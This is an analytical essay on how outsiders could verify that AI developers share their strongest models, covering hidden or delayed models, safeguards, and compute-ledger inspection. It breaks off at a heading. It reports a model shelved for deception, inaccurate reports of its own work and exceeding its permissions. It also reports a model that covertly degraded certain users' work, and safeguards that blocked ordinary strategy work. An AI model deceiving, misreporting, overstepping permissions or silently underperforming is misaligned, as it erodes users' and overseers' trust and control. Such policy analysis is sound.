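# Verifying that an AI developer shares its most capable model

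## What has to be verified, and why

Verifying that an AI developer shares its most capable model means checking, from outside the company, that the model it offers to others is as strong as any it keeps for itself. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the strongest AI systems, and their staff often use a new model for months before anyone else can. Some researchers want these companies to share access sooner and more evenly, because they fear what a small group could do with advanced AI that nobody else has. A company could easily evade a duty to do this by sharing a good model and keeping a better one, and the recipients would have no obvious way to tell.

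The *shared model* is the one a developer makes available to those it owes access, whether rivals, a regulator, selected partners or the public. An *internal model* is one that only the developer's staff and systems can use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that exclusive use can be temporary or permanent. The difference is hard to see from outside, because a model in its third week of testing before release looks just like one the developer never means to release.

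Strong internal models already exist. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models of this strength for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, the company's model.

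### The case for sharing

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest argument for sharing. It argues that anyone who wants to seize a state has long needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking would, in the report's view, loosen this constraint. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to these capabilities, which is the danger that sharing is meant to remove.

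The concern about exclusive access is that it would make a small group stronger relative to everyone else. If everyone had the same powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use the same tools to resist. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a head of state who wants to remove the limits on the office. That leader has to outmanoeuvre the people and institutions that enforce those limits, often over a long struggle. Strong AI would help, and it would help far more if the opponents had nothing similar.

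Forethought gives reasons to expect such a gap. Training costs are rising so fast that few organisations will be able to pay them, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leading project may pull away from the rest. A delay of a few months before release could then mean an enormous difference in capability. Access may also narrow inside companies. A company that restricts even its own employees' use of its most dangerous systems may still exempt a chief executive who demands unrestricted use. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but a company that automates their work no longer has that reason to give them access.

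The authors propose different access for different capabilities. They would have several government bodies oversee military capabilities and give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors should have the capabilities used in AI research, so that nobody can build in a secret loyalty too subtle for others to find. General strategic ability should go to the public where possible. Otherwise, it should go to a wide set of trusted parties: the company's board, many of its employees, auditors, legislators from more than one party, officials of friendly governments, journalists and academics. These people should get the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. If they get no access, they should at least be able to read the logs of how others use the system.

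Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first company to build one to hide it for months, for fear of public backlash, competitors and being shut down. (He guessed at the time that three to nine months typically passed between the first appearance of a new capability and its announcement.) During those months, a few dozen people would have to judge quickly, with much of the work automated, whether the system was trustworthy. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably get it wrong. Even if they got it right, the same small group would hold unprecedented power.

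Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he decided that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would learn the secrets whether or not the American public did. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from Stalin. He proposes that companies whose AI passes a certain level of capability publish their best internal test results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He calls this his "current stab" and admits that it would let some bad actors learn things sooner.

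The two proposals depend on different promises. Under Kokotajlo's, the company must list every model, since leaving one off defeats the purpose. Forethought's proposal depends on legislators getting the same model as the executive, since a legislator with a restricted version is no match for an executive with the full one.

There are serious objections to both. Some capabilities are dangerous in many hands, which is why Forethought would limit and monitor their use. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding software flaws. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* treats the choice of who gets such a model as a new form of power that no private company should hold by default, but concedes that forcing a company to sell to its competitors has downsides too. Aspen Digital seeks a middle course, in which a public debate sets common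 standards for early access to models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which partly answers the employees who told Mills that the newest models are too dangerous to release at all.

I don't think any of these objections is decisive against sharing with a limited group, but they are reasons to make the group smaller. That makes checking more important, because fewer people would be able to notice that something is missing. Unchecked sharing could even do harm, because a legislature that wrongly believes it has the best available AI has less reason to be on its guard.

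### What the law requires

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer to share its strongest model with rivals or with a range of outside parties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026, including American state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. The four duties that recur are writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risks of models and reducing those risks. A developer can do all four without letting anyone else use its best model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) similarly describes the enacted laws of California, New York and Illinois as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

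The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but this power doesn't let anyone else use the model. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which companies can show the federal government their models before release, though CSIS stresses that taking part is voluntary.

When Washington has compelled AI companies to act, it has narrowed access to their models. The same month, an export control directive briefly barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would add a power to stop releases. A duty to share would therefore be new law, and its drafters would have to decide exactly what a company must share, which is difficult because of how developers make a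 model.

### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs them. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

In *pretraining*, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous quantity of text from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Weeks or months of training on many thousands of chips produce a model that contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, because one question often follows another in the text it was trained on.

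*Post-training* makes a pretrained model useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and the software strengthens whatever led to attempts that pass a test. Post-training can greatly change a model's abilities. Developers can also make several finished models from one pretrained model, such as an assistant for the public and a specialist in mathematics.

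Throughout both stages, engineers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, partly so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A large training run produces many checkpoints, and each is a working model that someone can load and use while training continues.

Before release, the developer adds *safeguards*. Some are in the weights, because post-training has taught the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs. Companies also keep versions with few safeguards, known as "helpful-only" models, and Forethought notes that employees have had access to them.

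Finally, how the developer runs the model affects what it can do. A developer can connect it to a search engine or let it write and test its own programs. It can also use more computing time on each problem, by allowing longer reasoning or by running many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain hard problem on each attempt, and a correct solution is easy to recognise. With fifty independent attempts, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A user limited to one attempt therefore has, in practice, a much weaker AI than a user who can run fifty, even though the weights are identical.

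### What "most capable" can mean

Common terms such as "frontier model" do not determine which model a company would have to share. The Center for American Progress, for example, defines a frontier model by comparison with "today's most advanced models". That standard changes with every release, and it only works if someone can tell which of a company's models is the most advanced.

The duty could be read as covering the best weights, the set of numbers that would perform best if every model ran under the same conditions. This is simple to define, but it misses much of what matters, since tools and computing time can make the weaker of two models more useful. A duty to share the best complete system would account for these factors, but it is harder to specify what the company owes, because a system combines weights, software, instructions and hardware that engineers change from day to day.

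It is hard to decide when a duty to share should apply to an unfinished model. A firm's most capable model may be a checkpoint from last night, halfway through post-training and with no safeguards. The firm could fairly object that it should not have to release a model it has not tested. But if the law accepts that objection without limit, a firm can avoid the duty by never declaring a model finished, while its own researchers use each new checkpoint.

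The best model may also differ from task to task. Suppose model A scores 80 on programming and 60 on biology, while model B scores 70 and 75. An index that gives programming a weight of *w* and biology a weight of 1 − *w* scores A at 60 + 20*w* and B at 75 − 5*w*, so A scores higher only if *w* is greater than 0.6. Which model is stronger overall depends on *w*, so a company that chooses the index can choose which model it has to share.

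For Forethought's purpose, the task-by-task reading seems right, because a specialised hacking model that is mediocre at everything else could still give its owner a decisive advantage. A usable rule would probably have to specify which abilities it covers, fix the tools and computing budget for the comparison, and set the age at which a checkpoint starts to count.

### Completeness, identity and parity

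Once a rule defines "most capable", a company that says it complies is making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

*Completeness* is the claim that the developer has no model stronger than the ones it has declared. *Identity* is the claim that the model being served is the one that was declared or tested. It fails if a company submits one model for examination and then quietly runs a cheaper one for its users. *Parity* is the claim that outsiders can get as much out of the shared model as the developer's staff can. It fails if the model refuses requests from outsiders that it accepts from staff, or if outsiders lack tools that staff have. Even with the same model and tools, it can fail if outsiders have less computing time. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not be enough if only a few people or organizations control the computing power needed to get the best from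 it.

Identity is the easiest of the three to verify because the task is well defined, which is to check whether the weights being run match the declared ones. Parity is less clear-cut because it compares what two groups of people can achieve, but an assessor who could work under both groups' conditions could try the same problems under each and compare the results.

Completeness means that the company has no model stronger than the one it shared, so the assessor has nothing to examine directly. Honest disclosures cannot prove this, however many there are, and neither can a search that leaves even one server unchecked. A model is also easy to hide. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a stored model that nobody is running draws no power and leaves no trace in the records of the company's chips. The more promising approach is to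 track the computing power used for training. Strong models need a great deal of it, so an inspector who can account for it can narrow down where an undeclared model might have come from.

A developer's signed declaration that it has no stronger model can also become false within days, if the next checkpoint turns out to be better. It can even be false without anyone lying, because developers do not always know what their models can do. A model's strength may become clear only after someone finds the right tools or gives it more time to work. The declaration's accuracy therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the developer has tested its models.

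### What regulators and rivals can see and demand

Regulators have so far used their legal power mostly to obtain documents. New York's RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, requires developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model before deploying it, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. The federal government has more access. CSIS lists agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. But if a company doesn't plan to release a model, there is no release date to trigger such a test. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how thorough the federal review is, because its terms are secret. The Next Web reports that a coalition of advocacy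 groups from left and right has objected to this secrecy.

Researchers have suggested other information a regulator might ask for. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that before a large training run, companies tell the public or trusted partners when it will start and end, how much computing it will use and how capable they expect the resulting model to be. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds questions about models already in use inside the company, including who has access to them and how their abilities differ from those of public models. The answers would give an inspector claims to test, but on their own they are still the company's account of itself.

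Rival developers have no legal power to inspect one another. They can pay to use a competitor's public model, run their own tests on it and read what the competitor publishes. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange some information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the subjects covered as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A member may therefore learn that a worrying capability exists somewhere, but the agreement does not entitle it to use the model.

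Rivals do have expertise. They train similar models on similar chips, so they have a fair idea of what a given budget should produce and may notice when a competitor's shared model looks too weak for its cost. A regulator can demand the training records but may not know what is odd about them. Combining the rivals' expertise with the regulator's access would be difficult, because no company will happily let a competitor's engineers read its training logs.

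Northgate, an invented company, must share its best model with a regulator and two competitors. It declares a model called N4, and an inspector records a digital fingerprint of the weights. Every day the inspector checks the copy that the outsiders use against the fingerprint, and it always matches. Northgate's staff also use N4, but their version doesn't refuse requests, can run its own experiments, and gets fifty attempts at each problem where the outsiders' version gets one. On another cluster, Northgate has a checkpoint of N5 that has been better than N4 at AI research for six weeks, which it has not declared because N5 is unfinished.

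## How a firm could hold capability back

Northgate held capability back by leaving a stronger model off its list and by equipping its own staff better than it equipped the outsiders. Real AI companies do both in some form, usually openly and often for defensible reasons, which provides some evidence of how each practice looks from outside.

*Model access for third-parties*, a LessWrong post from mid-2026, ranks five ways outsiders could end up with weaker AI than a company's own employees. From most to least expected harm, they are models that companies never release, late releases, safeguards that staff do not face, prices and usage limits, and techniques such as fine-tuning that only staff can use. The post mainly concerns safety researchers and auditors and sets aside rival companies, governments and the general public, so the ranking may not hold for a duty to share with those groups.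 Such a duty also has to deal with distilled models and strong models that a company leaves unfinished.

### Keeping the strongest model off the list

A company can keep its best model unreleased. Outsiders see only the ordinary products and have no reason to suspect anything better unless someone tells them. If the company has declared that it has nothing stronger, its declaration is incomplete. It may also give the model only to chosen partners, such as an army or a chip supplier. A few more people then know about the model, but everyone else is no better off.

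In late June 2026 the LessWrong post put the chance at "maybe 10%" that the models then arriving would be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. It also said that AI systems better than human researchers would more likely than not stay off the open market until their makers had built superintelligence. A reader objected that companies need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing, and events since then fit the objection. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic began selling a stronger version of its public model. The author replied that a company could fund itself through private demonstrations to investors, government money or other lines of business, though no company has yet had to test this.

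Late release is harder to recognise, because outsiders do eventually get the model. They see a launch with new high scores, while staff may already be using its successor. Completeness fails for as long as the delay lasts, so a company whose internal models are always a few months ahead of its products is always in breach. The author guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The delay for Anthropic's Mythos falls within that range. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026. The public first got a model of the same class on 9 June, fifteen weeks later.

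The cost of such a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. Write *U*(*T*) for the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time *T*. Outsiders who are δ months behind have *U*(*T* − δ), so their disadvantage is the ratio *U*(*T*)/*U*(*T* − δ). If *U* doubles every three months, a three-month delay always costs outsiders a factor of two. If the doublings come faster and faster, the same three months cost more each time. The author illustrates this with figures for software research from an AI Futures forecasting model, and marks the two smallest as uncertain:

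| Date in the forecast | Staff with the newest model | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 2×? | 1.5×? |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

In June 2028, staff would be about 1.4 times as productive as outsiders three months behind, and by May 2029 about twenty times as productive. The author warns that the table probably overstates the gap, since AI will help less with most outsiders' work than with programming. The figures for 2029 are guesses built on a forecast, so no single one deserves much weight. But if progress accelerates, the same delay would give staff a larger advantage each year, and a rule that allows a fixed delay of, say, ninety days would become weaker.

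A firm could leave a model unfinished, as Northgate did with N5. Outsiders again see nothing, and the company can truthfully say that it has no stronger *finished* model. Completeness fails in substance, though perhaps not formally. Unfinished models can be very capable. When Anthropic assessed how useful Claude Mythos 5, the June 2026 successor to the first Mythos, would be for making biological weapons, it ran many of the tests on an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint. It expected that checkpoint's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not compare the two directly.

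A model can also stay unfinished for good reasons. In its account of Astra's path to release, OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, while it set stricter requirements for their training environment, and restarted the main run on 28 August. An inspector who looked only at the label "in training" could not tell whether a company had delayed a model for reasons like these or never intended to finish it.

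A company can distill its best model by training a smaller one on its outputs, then share only the smaller model. Outsiders see a fast, cheap product that may do well on familiar tests. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that a company could keep its customers happy this way for a long time, with steadily better and cheaper products, while nobody outside ever used the largest model from the latest pretraining run. The company fails completeness if it declares the small model as its best, and identity if it declares the large model but serves the small one. In the second case, recipients need some proof of which weights produce the responses they get. Distillation is also an ordinary way to cut costs, so its use is weak evidence of the company's intentions.

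### Sharing the weights and keeping the advantage

The remaining routes give outsiders the right model but still break parity, most visibly through price. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the launch price of Anthropic's public model as $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $50 per million that it writes, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Even at that price, a long research task that took 100 million tokens of output would cost $5,000 per attempt, and an outsider would pay $250,000 for the fifty attempts that Northgate's staff get. Outsiders can see the company's prices but not its records of how much computing its own staff use on the same problem. A legislator's office has no philanthropist to cover such bills, though the LessWrong post suggests that philanthropists could cover those of safety groups, perhaps into the billions of dollars, if companies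 charged no markup.

Staff can also have better tools than outsiders, who get a standard interface and see a competent general model. Staff can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the work they want, and connect it to software built for that work. The LessWrong author ranks this route last, arguing that companies will already have tuned their models for research and programming and that much of the improvement will carry over to other work. That is plausible for someone who wants to use the model as an assistant. But a commenter pointed out that people who study models rather than use them have more need for fine-tuning and access to a model's internal workings. These people would include the auditors whom Forethought wants to look for secret loyalties.

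The author ranked safeguards third and expected them to matter little, having heard no complaints from safety researchers. In the replies, however, one researcher called cybersecurity safeguards "a huge issue" for work on controlling untrusted AI systems. Another, at Forethought, said that Anthropic's new public model blocked ordinary strategy work "reasonably often", even when the task was only to review a document. Safeguards probably deserve a higher rank.

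Safeguards reduce a model's capability much more on some tasks than on others. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with them, confirms that the two have the same weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, the model triggered a safeguard and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, the gap was only 0.3 points. Anthropic gave no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, which requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the safeguards block that kind of task. In cybersecurity,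 Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic called Fable 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, and the public could use its weights from the first day. The release would therefore have satisfied a duty to share the best weights, even though users could not get the model's full capability in the fields where it mattered most.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic told users about those safeguards in its launch post, which said that Fable would pass requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The 319-page system card added a fourth area that the post had left out, the development of frontier language models. Fable would still answer requests in this area, but less effectively, and the user would not know. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, developing infrastructure to spread training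 across many machines, and designing AI chips. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and Willison (2026) quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

Anthropic named three methods. *Prompt modification* changes the instructions that reach the model with the user's request. *Steering vectors* are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour as it runs. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of weights, often added for the purpose, and leaves the rest unchanged. The first two do not change the stored weights, so a fingerprint of those weights would still match. A check would detect the third only if it also covered any added weights.

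*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the day after the launch, records Anthropic's original estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect could have been severe for those organisations, even though it was negligible for a typical customer. If 0.1% of organisations sent an average share of the traffic, and all the affected requests came from them, then 0.03 ÷ 0.1, or about 30%, of their requests would have got a weakened answer. The group would probably include rival developers, who would be among the recipients under many sharing rules.

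Anthropic said it limited its model because it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems posed similar risks but who might not have comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but such terms mostly restrain customers who intend to follow them. Anthropic explained why it hid the limits in a statement collected in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests, so the company could release it quickly with few false alarms.

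*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds a technical argument on Anthropic's side. Some automated attacks on safeguards try thousands of variations and keep whichever the safeguard fails to flag. A model that does slightly worse work instead gives the attacker little information about which variations succeeded. But the post also asks why Anthropic did not use secrecy against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attack would matter more, if it was so much more secure. Anthropic's explanation about speed and false alarms doesn't fully answer that.

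The reaction was fast and almost entirely hostile. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried, which would widen the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Safety researchers, much of whose work involves training models, complained that they couldn't tell whether Fable was working at full capability. Users also can't report a wrongly triggered safeguard if they don't know about it, and the company could widen the safeguard's scope without anyone noticing.

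Anthropic backed down within about a day, saying that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Programs that connect to the model directly get a refusal with a stated reason, unless their developer has asked for an automatic fallback. The restriction stayed in force, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out. Anthropic also warned that the visible version would wrongly flag requests more often. One LessWrong commenter found that anything to do with pretraining triggered it, even for toy models, while another used about two million tokens for research on small models without being blocked.

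The public learned of the hidden limits from a paragraph Anthropic had written, and might not have found out otherwise. After the change, one user working on the mathematics of a published paper had a request fall back to Opus 4.8, and said the answer was good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. Commenters disagreed about whether a determined state could have detected the original limits. One thought its experts would spot the pattern in hours, while another doubted that people who had never seen the full model at work could recognise the weakened one. The second view seems more convincing when testers have only one version to look at, which is a reason to test the staff's version beside the outsiders', as a later section describes. Clumsy limits may be easier to notice. Anthropic's early prototypes of the limits made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, in a way that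 resembled distress, though the launched version caused no measurable increase in such signs.

### Models withheld in the open

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company announcing a strong model and openly restricting it. As Futurism recounts, researchers had used it to find thousands of flaws in widely used open-source code. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations so that defenders could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Completeness was intact, at least from the announcement onwards, because everybody else knew about the model and the restriction, but most of the people Forethought would want to include had no access.

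The effect of a sharing rule depends on which partners the firm chooses. Anthropic chose organisations that ran critical software, so it would have turned away even a safety institute with perfect security. The LessWrong post describes an earlier expectation that excellent security would be enough for an outside group to qualify. Anthropic's choice suited patching software, but it would do little to help a legislature keep watch on an executive with better AI.

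Restricted versions have since become normal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it would keep the model's strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that same month, again describes one model in two forms. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also reserves its most cyber-capable configuration for vetted defenders. Futurum advises business customers to assume that what they can buy is a step behind what the developers have.

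OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release it. The launch had been planned for October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor, including inaccurate reports of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was also not good enough at staying within the tasks and permissions users had given it.

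Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) also quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". This implies that a model can fail the test for release and still pass the test for internal use. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. It is unclear from Jain's remarks whether employees kept working with GPT-6.1 Astra after September. If they did, OpenAI had a declared internal model that was probably stronger than anything it sold.

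### Whether delay is a good idea

The best argument for delay is that some capabilities are more useful to attackers than to anyone else, at least at first. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had sixteen hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without specialist knowledge beat all three teams that had it. Six teams are too few to prove much, and the task was benign, but Anthropic treated the result as its strongest single sign that the model could substitute for rare expertise in designing new biological weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 stayed below its threshold for that danger, but acknowledged that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

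*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay is often a mistake, mainly because of AI systems that do AI research. Suppose a company uses such a system internally to build its successor. If the first system has bad goals, or is secretly loyal to a few people, it can pass on those goals or loyalties, and by the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene. On this view, the danger begins with internal use, so delaying public release does not reduce it. Delay also prevents people outside the company from learning what AI can do and from using it for defence and research. When the company finally releases a system, the jump in capability is larger and society is less prepared.

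The post accepts that delaying a public release probably reduces misuse in the short run, and that biological attacks may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Its largest concern is that public release lets rivals use a model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. Delaying release might also be a first step towards slowing development itself. The post still concludes, tentatively, that a company should not delay a public release unless it also slows its internal use and development. It also argues that it would have been best to release Mythos soon after training.

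That conclusion seems too strong for models that are good at finding software flaws, because a few weeks' head start for defenders is clearly useful even if the company's own staff keep working at full speed. It is more persuasive for models that accelerate AI research. Delay is supposed to prevent a faster race, but the race continues inside the company, and the delay mainly ensures that nobody else can keep up. Sharing with a limited group of legislators, auditors and officials would avoid some of the risks of a public launch. The post's author guesses that this loses most of the benefits, but those benefits include broad public awareness, which a duty of the kind Forethought proposes does not depend on.

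### Telling a safety delay from concealment

Because safety delays and concealment look alike from outside, a sharing rule needs some way to tell them apart. A rule that treated every delay as a breach would have pushed OpenAI to hand over GPT-6.1 Astra despite its test results, or to stop running tests that might produce unfavorable results. A rule that accepted any mention of safety would excuse every delay, because every strong model is dangerous in some respect. A company also can't be at fault for withholding a model that the government has told it not to share. Besides the export controls on Mythos and Fable, the US government restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer.

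What a company does with its model is easier to check than its motives. Anthropic's reason for limiting Fable's help with AI development was that other developers might be less careful, but the limits also protected its lead over its competitors. Both considerations may have influenced the decision, and even the people who made it might not know which mattered more.

A company that delays for safety can report the model and its test results to the regulator as soon as it decides to hold the model back. OpenAI voluntarily did part of this in its announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra. Recipients who know that a stronger model exists can at least take it into account and ask for supervised access. Deception and a tendency to exceed instructions are good reasons not to let millions of people run a model on their own computers, but weaker reasons to keep a few auditors from studying it on the developer's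 machines.

A genuine safety problem should also restrict how the firm's own staff use the model. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements after it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pause restricted OpenAI's own work, which makes its explanation easier to believe. Engineers still have to run a faulty model to repair it, so an inspector would need to see what they were running it for. Northgate's N5 would count as a safety delay if the company had reported it and kept it in a test environment until it was fixed, and as concealment if its engineers were already using it to build N6.

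## Accounting for computing power

Northgate can leave N5 off its list of models, but it could not have trained N5 without thousands of chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and usually leave invoices behind. An inspector can therefore check for undeclared work with a *compute ledger*. The inspector lists the AI chips a company owns or rents, works out how much computation they could have done in a year, and subtracts the work the company has declared, such as training runs, research experiments and answers to customers. Anything left over is waste, a mistake or undeclared work, so the inspector investigates it.

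The method comes from research on how governments could enforce limits on AI training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Companies would keep enough records of each run to prove how they had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Shavit intended the system to leave consumer devices alone and keep companies' models and data confidential.

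*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, says inspectors must confirm both that declared work is what the company says it is and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a weakness in one would not ruin the scheme. The ledger falls mainly under the sensor layer, in which secure computers repeat samples of the declared work and meters show whether that work adds up to the total. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and it acknowledges that many of these technologies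 have yet to be built or stress-tested.

### The size of a hidden run

The ledger starts with the computation a company's chips could have done:

capacity = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do each second if it never has to wait. *Utilisation* is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose Northgate has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and suppose they run at 40% utilisation. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so Northgate's capacity is

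100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

A second formula estimates how much of this a model needs:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters here are the model's weights. For each token of text, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, and the formula counts only those. A model that uses 400 billion weights per token and learns from 40 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ FLOP.

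If N5 was that size, its pretraining used about 8% of Northgate's computing power for the year. The full cluster could have done it in 29 days, and a tenth of the chips could have done it in under ten months. An inspector whose total may be wrong by 10% could not tell the missing 8% from an ordinary error.

Errors of that size are easy to make. If Northgate told the inspector that its utilisation was 36.8% rather than 40%, the capacity figure would drop by enough to leave out all of N5. Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. In a LessWrong reply to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that older chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. An inspector who assumed that a Rubin cluster had used 16-bit numbers when it had used 8-bit ones could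 miss most of its computation.

Counting chip-hours avoids some of these problems, since a chip that spent an hour training N5 did not spend that hour on anything else. But the company can still overstate how long declared jobs took, so the inspector needs to know how fast the chips should have run.

The method also becomes less sensitive as companies grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s. Under the same assumptions, a company with a tenth of that could do about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be 0.4% of its total. A 6% error in the ledger could conceal fifteen runs of that size.

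### Listing the chips

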